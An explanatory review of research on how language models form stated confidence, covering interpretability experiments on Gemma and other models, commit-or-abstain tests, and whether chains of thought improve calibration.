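A language model selects its answer using token probability. People are more confident in answers that come to them easily, and token probability is the closest thing a model has to this ease, or fluency. On a first-order account, the model states high confidence when the tokens of its answer were highly probable. On a second-order account, it assesses how well the finished answer fits the question, so it may state low confidence even when those tokens were highly probable.

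The two accounts differ most clearly on errors. Suppose the evidence favors one of two options by 60% to 40%. A first-order judge picks the first option with 60% confidence, and it can never rate its own choice below 50%. On an open question, the most probable answer may be only 20% likely, so a first-order judge could suspect that its answer is wrong, but it would still have no better one to offer.

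### Where the rating forms

Dharshan Kumaran and five colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these accounts in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*. They showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate each answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

Gemma might work out its confidence rating only when asked for it, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later. Activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point, so activations at the line break just after the answer can't reflect the request for a rating that follows. To distinguish the two possibilities, the researchers altered activations at the line break and elsewhere in several ways.

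The steering experiment used the difference between Gemma's average activations for its 25 highest-rated and 25 lowest-rated answers. It included only correct answers, so that the difference would reflect confidence rather than correctness. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

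Patching means restoring part of a computation after damaging it. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that Gemma no longer had information about what the answer was, and its confidence ratings fell to the lowest step. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer. Restoring them at the line break recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring them at the next token recovered none.

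The activations at the line break might simply encode the answer's content, so the researchers also swapped them between questions. When a high-rated answer received activations from a low-rated one, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Control swaps between answers with similar ratings did not produce these shifts.

The last method traced the route. Attention is the mechanism by which the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens, and researchers can block it between particular tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, the results were:

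| Blocked link | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the rating position to the question and answer | about 10%, same as a control link | none |
| From the rating position to the line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |

Gemma therefore seems to gather information from the answer at the line break and pass it to the position where it outputs its rating. But with the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link between those two positions had no effect, probably because the information also travelled through the hundred or so tokens between them.

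The evaluation may be less automatic than the researchers suggest. They began the prompt by telling Gemma that it would see a question and an answer it had given before, which might invite an evaluation. But the evaluation occurred before the prompt's instruction to give a rating.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for Gemma, on mathematics and exam questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, restoring the activations after the final answer again recovered confidence, but erasing them had no effect. Information about the upcoming confidence rating built up over the chain of thought and peaked at its end, so Magistral could probably retrieve it from there.

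### More than token probability

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the lowest, together accounted for only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the line break accounted for a further 38%. This result and the finding that altering activations before the answer leaves the rating unchanged are strong evidence against a pure first-order account. The researchers interpret the extra information in the line-break activations as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

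A richer evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. In the same experiment, average token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the ratings did. The 38% is variation in the ratings, which can vary for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the extra content helps Gemma catch its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated each answer. It then saw each answer again, said whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It called 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

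Token probability predicted these yes-or-no judgments with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among the wrong answers, token probability was no better than chance (0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. Something other than token probability therefore influences which errors Gemma flags. But "Is this answer correct?" and "How likely is this answer to be correct?" are nearly the same question, so the two replies should agree even if both are based on poor information.

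The second answers are better evidence that the model has useful information. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, and Gemma always picked its most probable token, so luck in sampling can't explain the gain. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, a probe at the line break predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while a combination of token probabilities and stated confidence did no better than chance (0.48). The probe therefore picks up a weak signal about correctness that the stated confidence doesn't convey.

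### Standing by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is correct with how well it predicts the model's later behavior. Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all without a chain of thought, answered two sets of multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. A later, separate prompt showed each model its answer again and asked it either to commit to the answer, which would show it to a fictitious user, or to abstain.

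For each measure of confidence, Kumaran computed

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The first term is the chance that an answer the model committed to had higher confidence than one it withheld. A positive $\Delta$ means confidence predicts the model's choice to commit or withhold better than it predicts correctness.

| | AUROC for correctness | Median $\Delta$ |
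|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, verbal scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.018 |

The row for numbers from 0 to 100 excludes Gemma 4's results on the harder question set, where it answered 100 almost every time. The prompt for the later choice to answer or abstain told the models to be cautious and that some questions had no correct option. With a neutral prompt, the models abstained less often overall, but the difference between stated confidence and token probability remained.

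### The threshold objection

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model estimates correctness poorly, states that estimate as its confidence, and abstains whenever the estimate is below 0.6. Its stated confidence would then predict abstention perfectly and correctness badly.

Kumaran anticipates this objection and contrasts two accounts. In one, stated confidence $C$ is evidence of correctness $T$ plus noise. In the other, it also has a component $D$ that concerns readiness to commit and is unrelated to correctness:

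$$C=T+\text{noise}\qquad\text{or}\qquad C=T+D.$$

Since $T$ can't be observed, Kumaran used calibrated token probability $P$, the best predictor of correctness in these models, as a stand-in. A fitted line predicted $C$ from $P$, and Kumaran kept what the line left unexplained:

$$r=C-(a+bP).$$

On the first account, $r$ is noise and should predict nothing, whereas on the second it should predict abstention but not correctness. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, $r$ for the verbal scale predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. In the reverse test, token probability still predicted correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63) after stated confidence was removed from it.

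This reply works only if the noise arises when the model writes down its rating. If the noise is already in the model's evaluation of its answer, it will affect the later choice too. Suppose a model correctly answers "Canberra" with moderate probability, then wrongly judges that the answer doesn't fit the question. It will give a low rating and later abstain. Such errors can be unrelated to correctness and still predict abstention, as $D$ does.

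Kumaran's test therefore shows that the part of stated confidence beyond token probability contains little accurate information about correctness. The model could still be reporting its own estimate of being right. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can count as confidence, but argues that stated confidence is better understood as a sign of readiness to commit.

This conclusion is in tension with the earlier one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* treated the content beyond token probability as a richer self-evaluation, while the later study found that it mostly concerns whether the model will stand by its answer. Both descriptions could fit a self-evaluation that is partly separate from token probability but often mistaken. But the later result undermines the hope that the additional content makes stated confidence a better guide to whether an answer is correct, at least on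 these multiple-choice questions.

### The choice before the question

Kumaran also trained probes on activations at the first token after the answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. In Gemma 4, the probes predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The figures for Gemma 3 were similar (0.95 and 0.64). A probe at the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had answered, predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.68, so most of the signal appeared only once there was an answer to evaluate.

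The signal was close to a yes-or-no decision. Along the direction that best predicted Gemma 4's choice, its answers fell into two clusters. The smaller cluster contained about 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 later abstained.

The directions for the choice and for correctness were almost perpendicular. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by a separate group, found the same for stated confidence and accuracy, and also found that the angle between those two directions depended on the task. In Qwen2.5 7B, they were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (a cosine of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction). When the model had to answer and rate its confidence in one reply, they pointed partly in opposite directions (−0.63).

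To test whether the signal affects the choice, Kumaran took the direction in Gemma 4's activations that separates high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 toward low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it seldom abstained anyway. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate (a cosine of about 0.80), so this causal result comes from only one model. Kumaran and colleagues had already shown in Gemma 3 that steering along a direction based on token probability also changes how often the model abstains.

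Google DeepMind employees wrote all these Kumaran studies, and the company also makes the Gemma models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* discloses this as a conflict of interest. The behavioral results also cover models from other companies, but most of the experiments on activations used Gemma.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the commit-or-abstain test with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. The models answered four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Each model saw its chain of thought again when it rated its answer and when it chose whether to commit. Stated confidence predicted the choice better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median gap of 0.16.

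In the seven combinations where token probability was available, its gap was close to zero (median about −0.03). But token probability is a poorer proxy for evidence of correctness in these models, because a model has often settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning and gives that answer a high probability whether it is right or wrong. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations.

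Kumaran removed both token probability and actual correctness from these models' stated confidence. The remainder kept a median of 87% of the original ratings' power to predict abstention, so the ratings and the decisions to abstain share something besides accuracy. But this does not repeat the key test of whether the remainder predicts correctness, because removing correctness guarantees that it can't. The threshold objection is therefore harder to dismiss for reasoning models than for the others.

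### What pushes ratings up

None of this explains why models rate so many wrong answers highly. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its ratings. Two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, answered factual questions and then rated their answers from 0 to 99. Before a model writes a number, it gives every possible next token a score. The researchers measured how strongly a model favored high ratings by taking the average score of six numbers from 70 to 99 and subtracting the average score of six numbers from 0 to 30.

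They then replaced each of the models' wrong answers with the right one, as if the model had written it. In some cases, the model's tendency to state high confidence was much stronger for its own wrong answer than for the right one. The researchers used these cases to trace which components were responsible.

Most of the effect came from a few components in the middle and late layers. Qwen has 527,743 possible connections between components, and removing the 3,000 most important ones eliminated 75% to 79% of the effect. Eight of the ten most important components on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, were also among the top ten on two other question sets. So the same small part of the model seems to raise ratings whatever the subject.

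Zhao and colleagues then weakened the effect by subtracting, at ten of these components, the direction that separated the model's own wrong answers from the right replacements. At the strength that gave the lowest ECE, the results were:

| | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
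| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

The improvements were much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The researchers didn't report AUROC for MMLU, so lower ratings for every answer could account for much of the gain. Qwen answered 62.5% of the questions correctly. If it had stated a confidence of 62.5% every time, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Both are better than its scores after the intervention, even though a constant rating can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

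Zhao and colleagues compared their interventions with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to accuracy using answers graded for correctness. Platt scaling gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues present the interventions mainly as evidence about the mechanism, not as the best way to correct ratings.

The researchers also tested whether these components respond to correctness. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the right answer ("politician"), a paraphrase of it ("political leader"), another wrong occupation ("priest") or something unrelated ("board game"). Across many such questions, all four kinds of replacement reduced the pull toward high confidence by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 points. The components therefore pulled more strongly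 toward high confidence for Qwen's original answer than for a replacement, whether the replacement was right or wrong.

This applies to the cases the researchers selected, in which the right answer lowered the model's confidence. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and different components were responsible. The two sets had none of their top ten components in common. So some part of the model may respond to correctness, even if the part that inflates ratings does not.

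The text contained no sign that someone had replaced Qwen's answer, so Qwen could detect a replacement only because the new answer differed from the one it would have given. Gemma showed a similar preference in the error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues, who used $d'$ to measure how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with 0 being chance. It scored 1.67 on its own answers and at least 2.57 when the researchers supplied the wrong answers, even plausible ones. If a model evaluates an answer with the same faulty knowledge that produced it, separating the evaluation from token probability won't be enough to expose the error.

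## Does reasoning first make a model's stated confidence more accurate?

A model that judges an answer with the same faulty knowledge that produced it needs new information, which a chain of thought can supply. While reasoning, the model may recall a fact that conflicts with its first answer, or solve a problem a second way and get a different result. Its stated confidence can then reflect what it has just written. But a chain of thought can also produce more arguments for the first answer, which would make the model more confident without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

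### Reasoning models and their counterparts

The main evidence that reasoning helps comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions, and the other four contain exam questions that need reasoning. They told every model to work through the question, assess its confidence, and then pick one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The chat models therefore also reasoned step by step, but they seldom explored alternatives or backtracked.

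Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their full tables show one more exception, in which R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly worse ECE than its counterpart on one set of mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). The tables also list identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six sets, which looks like a copying error and leaves six comparisons in doubt.

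The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning barely changes how many of them a model gets right. Any gain in confidence therefore can't come just from being better at the questions. On TriviaQA, the four reasoning models unaffected by the duplicated figures compared with their chat counterparts as follows (R1-Distill-Qwen and OR1-Preview share one, Qwen2.5):

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
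|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (chat) | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| OR1-Preview (reasoning) | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (chat) | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 |

All four reasoning models were better calibrated, but only GLM-Z1 was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 0.013 difference between Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen is smaller than the variation the researchers found when they resampled the questions. The difference also disappeared when R1-Distill-Qwen picked its tokens at random according to their probabilities, as its developers recommend, instead of always taking the most probable one.

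The ten-level scale may hide part of the gain in discrimination. When the models could give any number as their confidence, the reasoning model's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.15 higher than its counterpart's in all four families and on both factual sets. But on NonambigQA the reasoning models' ECE was no better than their counterparts' in three of the four families, and GLM's was clearly worse (0.306 against 0.217). So whether reasoning seems to improve calibration or discrimination depends partly on how the models are asked for their confidence.

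Yoon and colleagues' three exceptions are all multiple-choice sets on which a chat model had the higher AUROC. The chat models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the closest option and stated 85%. A calculated answer that matches none of the options must be wrong, so the mismatch is a sound reason for lower confidence, though the researchers call this an unearned advantage.

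Comparing different models can't show that reasoning is responsible, because reasoning models are also trained differently. Qwen3 can answer with or without its long chain of thought, using the same weights. In a version of the test that offered only the ten phrases, without probabilities, turning reasoning on lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

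The researchers also showed three chat models examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on three other questions and asked them to reason in the same way. The chat models' AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.63–0.71 to 0.78–0.80, while their accuracy changed by about two points at most. At least on factual questions, then, a chat model can get much of the benefit by imitating a reasoning model's output, without the special training.

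### Which part of the reasoning helps?

To find out what kind of text helps, Yoon and colleagues removed one element at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and had the model give its answer and confidence again after the edited text. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of its answers stayed between 72% and 73% with every edited version.

| Text before the answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reasoning | 0.042 | 0.782 |
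| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the model's explicit assessment of its own confidence made little difference. The improvement came from reasoning about the question. Removing the alternatives, which left only the case for the final answer, made the model as overconfident as it was without reasoning. This resembles the experiment in which people's confidence became more realistic only when they wrote down a reason against their answer.

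One-sided reasoning still made the model somewhat better at spotting its errors than no reasoning. On NonambigQA, it kept most of the gain in AUROC (0.728, against 0.749 with the complete text and 0.618 with no reasoning). This may be because arguments for wrong answers are less detailed. If the model can recall only that a name sounds right, the argument that remains contains little detail, and a reader could notice that.

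Oddly, without hedges the model was worse calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time, and the answers it gave 95% were generally right. One explanation is that hedges lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which brings average confidence closer to actual accuracy but makes it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by their stated confidence.

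Another possible explanation is that the editing added information. The chains were rewritten by GPT-4.1, a larger model that probably knows many of the answers. In a published example about the Danish Order of the Elephant, GPT-4.1 changed "I don't recall any orders named Elephant from those countries" to "there are no orders named Elephant from those countries", which turns a failure to remember into a statement of fact. If GPT-4.1 made such statements more readily when they were true, its knowledge would have made R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence more accurate.

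### Writing down the alternatives

None of these gains requires the model to inspect its own memory. Yoon and colleagues tracked R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence as it worked out which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. Its answer was always Cleisthenes, which is correct, but its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it mentioned Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Anyone reading the text could have adjusted their confidence in the same way.

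On this account, a model that answers immediately picks one continuation from a range of possible ones, and the others don't appear in the text. If it reasons first, it writes out some of the alternatives and can then weigh them like any other evidence in its prompt.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this idea on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, using 270 factual and mathematical questions. They controlled how long the model reasoned by adding the word "Wait" if it stopped early and cutting it off when it reached the limit. They compared its stated confidence with semantic entropy, a method that draws ten answers without reasoning, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

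| | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Facts, reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Facts, ten separate answers | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics, reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, ten separate answers | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 0.18, while accuracy barely changed. Across all the questions, longer reasoning improved discrimination between right and wrong answers, as average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80% while confidence in right answers stayed near 95%.

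A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the reasoning, listed the answers DeepSeek had considered, and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. A prediction spread more evenly over the candidates counted as greater uncertainty. When the reasoning was about 3,400 tokens long, this outside estimate identified DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. Without any reasoning to read, the two estimates were only weakly related.

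The reader matched DeepSeek's accuracy, but their scores correlated at only 0.57, so DeepSeek's confidence also varied for reasons that the reader's estimate didn't capture. The comparison may slightly overstate the reader's accuracy, because the researchers added the correct answer to its list of candidates even when the reasoning had never mentioned it.

Podolak and Verma's results support the claim that DeepSeek reported its uncertainty much better once it had written down the alternatives. Their conclusion that the model has no hidden uncertainty it could report directly goes too far. Even without reasoning, DeepSeek's confidence on factual questions was better than chance, and probes can detect signs in a model's activations, before it answers, that its answer will be correct.

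A model that relies on its own text can also be influenced by anything in that text. Some models delegated more after Saxena and Upadhyay inserted a sentence of doubt, although the models could have kept reasoning and rejected it.

### Five attempts at one answer

Whether written alternatives help depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone asks a model when two countries signed a minor treaty, and the model's memory produces 1871 on 60% of attempts and 1874 on the other 40%. Five independent attempts will most often split three to two in favor of 1871, which suggests a confidence of 60%. The chance that all five agree is only

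$$0.6^5+0.4^5\approx 0.09.$$

For a better-known treaty, whose date the model recalls on 95% of attempts, the chance that all five agree on that date is $0.95^5\approx 0.77$. Five matching attempts are therefore good evidence that the model has a firm answer. (The answer may still be wrong, if the training text repeated a false date.)

Now suppose that the model writes "1871" and then makes four more attempts with that answer already in the text. If it starts from 1871 each time and judges that it sounds right, all five answers will agree, whether the treaty is obscure or well known. Counting the matching answers then gives 100% confidence for both treaties, so the model has become more certain of both dates and its confidence no longer distinguishes them.

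Real chains of thought lie somewhere between these extremes. A model's first attempt stays in its context during the second, but the second may still produce a different answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes evidence that when reasoning models re-examine their earlier work, they mostly confirm it and rarely change the final answer. The survey also cites work that finds reflection more useful.

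In Podolak and Verma's experiment, ten separate answers detected errors better than a single chain of about the same length. Anchoring would explain this, since the separate answers couldn't influence one another. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods produced different final answers, and in mathematics the chain got more than twice as many right.

Separate attempts can also share a mistake, and reasoning seems to make this more likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per question from Qwen3 with its reasoning on and off, at two model sizes and on five sets of questions. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

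$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers to the question and $n_a$ the number that gave the particular wrong answer $a$. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. In the smaller model, for example, it rose from 0.60 to 0.75 on MMLU-Pro. The rise remained when Althoubi looked only at questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it doesn't just reflect the harder questions that are left when a model makes fewer errors.

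As a result, agreement among separate answers predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on, though it still predicted it well in both modes. For the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 without reasoning to 0.918 with it on the mathematics problems used to fit the measures, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four sets. Reasoning can thus improve a model's stated confidence while making agreement among its repeated answers a somewhat weaker predictor of correctness.

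### Long chains as a cue to error

The length of a chain of thought is another cue that needs no introspection. Models tend to write more before a wrong answer than before a right one. On four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median chain before a wrong answer was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median chain before a right one, although the two sets of lengths overlapped heavily.

The simplest explanation is that hard questions take longer and also produce more errors, much as people took longer to study word pairs that they later forgot. But length also predicts accuracy among answers to the same question. In *The Virtues of Brevity*, Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models attempt 400 competition mathematics problems five times each. DeepSeek R1 was right in 85.0% of its attempts. Its shortest solution to each problem was right 89.0% of the time,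 and its longest 78.2%. Picking the shortest did about as well as taking the majority answer (89.2%). The other two models showed the same pattern. The effect was weaker on programming problems, where Grok-3-mini's shortest solution was no better than its average one.

The researchers suggest that training may have created part of this link. Common training methods divide the penalty for a wrong answer by the number of tokens in the solution. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token in a solution of 1,000 tokens, but 0.0001 per token in one of 10,000. A model that could detect a failing attempt would therefore learn to keep writing. If so, length would reflect an unstated judgment about correctness, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

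Althoubi found that the length of a model's working predicted correctness no better in models trained to reason than in others. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 in eight models, and the highest figure was for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has no such training. On multiple-choice questions, the range was only 0.52 to 0.80. Open-answer problems differ far more in how much working they need, so length is more informative for them.

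The number of hedges may partly reflect how much a model writes. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether Qwen3 8B was right on those mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi controlled for length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, no better than chance. Other evidence suggests that hedges can provide a little information beyond length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that hedges were denser in wrong attempts than in right ones after controlling for length, but in only one of two tasks. When Dinardi and colleagues compared two correct solutions to the same problem, the longer one had more hedges per hundred words in 58% to 68% of cases.

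Longer reasoning sometimes accompanies better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models had to extract causes and effects from documents, and most did slightly better when they wrote more. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 for its shortest quarter of reasoning chains to 0.58 for its longest. A long chain may mean that a model is struggling if the task is a mathematics problem, but that it is reading thoroughly if the task is to analyze a document. A model that always treated length as a sign of error would therefore misjudge its accuracy on tasks like this one.

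These studies show what an outsider could infer by counting tokens, but not that models themselves lower their stated confidence after a long chain of reasoning.

### Growing certainty

Several experiments suggest that reasoning makes models overconfident. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC had labeled its confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and the models had to guess the label. The researchers converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared the average guess with the average true label.

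Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about how firmly experts had classified substances as causing cancer, its overestimate rose from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements didn't keep pace. It was 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% with a small budget, 35.7% at 768 tokens, and 41.7% again at the maximum of 24,576 tokens. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the early gain may be chance, but the later drop is less likely to be.

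But the models had to estimate how confident experts were. A model could overestimate the experts' confidence in a claim about sea level and still judge fairly accurately how likely its own guess of the label was to be right. Lacombe and colleagues did not ask the models how likely their guesses were to be right, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model monitors its own knowledge. It does show that reasoning can bias a judgment about evidence, which is a reason for concern.

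Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web raised its accuracy to 88.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model needed evidence rather than more thought. But the reports are online, with the labels printed after the statements, so the search may have found the answers.

The experiment on reasoning in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* comes closer to self-monitoring. Qwen2.5 7B wrote solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers then cut each solution off at various points and asked the model whether it could solve the problem correctly, measuring

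$$J=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

As the model saw more of its own solution, $J$ moved toward 1 on the problems for which it finally said yes, and toward 0 on those for which it finally said no. The AUROC, which measures how well $J$ predicts the model's own final yes or no, also rose. It was bound to rise, because the model's current judgment resembles its final one more closely as it gets nearer to it. This AUROC does not take into account whether the solution was right, so a model that became completely sure of all its wrong solutions would produce the same curve.

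Models seem to grow more certain as they reason, whether their answers are right or wrong. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5's uncertainty about its next token declined during its solutions to school mathematics problems, both when the final answer was right and when it was wrong. The pattern of decline differed in places between the two groups, and the way uncertainty changed over the whole solution helped predict correctness. Looking only at the model's certainty at the end would miss much of this information.

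### Banning "wait" and "hmm"

If particular phrases in the reasoning make a model overconfident, banning them might reduce the overconfidence. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (2026), using nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning and measured the model's confidence as the probability of the option it chose. They then used regression to estimate which words and short phrases in the reasoning were associated with higher or lower confidence.

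Some phrases that suggest hesitation went with higher confidence, including "wait" and "hmm" in R1 Llama, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The paper also lists "perhaps", but its figures show much lower confidence with "perhaps" by itself and higher confidence with longer phrases such as "answer alternatively perhaps".

The researchers then told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in seven of the nine models, and the abstract describes this as calibration without a drop in performance. R1 Llama's results contradict that description:

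| R1 Llama | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 0.245 | 0.620 | 0.691 |
| Told to avoid the phrases | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.528 |
| Told to use the phrases | 0.267 | 0.488 | 0.728 |

With the phrases banned, the model was about as accurate as random guessing among four options, and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was low because its confidence had dropped along with its accuracy. Accuracy also fell in Phi-4 and Llama 3.3, although it rose in several other models.

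It is also doubtful that the phrases caused the improvements elsewhere. Telling models to *use* the phrases lowered ECE in five of the nine. In Phi-4 mini, ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128 with an instruction to avoid the phrases and to 0.132 with an instruction to use them. When opposite instructions have nearly the same effect, most of that effect probably comes from adding an instruction, regardless of its content.

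The study by Ozaki and colleagues is more useful as evidence about token probability. With ordinary reasoning, the probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.69 in the six reasoning models. Once the reasoning has settled on an option, the model gives that option a high probability whether or not it is right.

Althoubi found a more severe form of the problem in Qwen3 8B. In a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was correct, a higher answer probability raised the predicted chance of correctness when reasoning was off and lowered it when reasoning was on. Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Fu and colleagues in which reasoning raised models' confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones.

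Stated confidence and token probability can diverge after a model reasons. The probability of the final token mostly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning, while stated confidence can also reflect the alternatives and objections raised along the way.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each experiment measured.

| | What the model judged | Measure of confidence | Who set the length |
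|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Its own answer | Stated, ten levels | Mostly the model |
| Podolak and Verma | Its own answer | Stated, 0 to 100% | The researchers |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Experts' confidence in a claim | Label chosen | Limit set by the researchers |
| Ozaki and colleagues | Its own answer | Token probability | The model |
| *Feeling of Knowing* | Whether it could solve the problem | Probability of "yes" | The researchers cut the text off |

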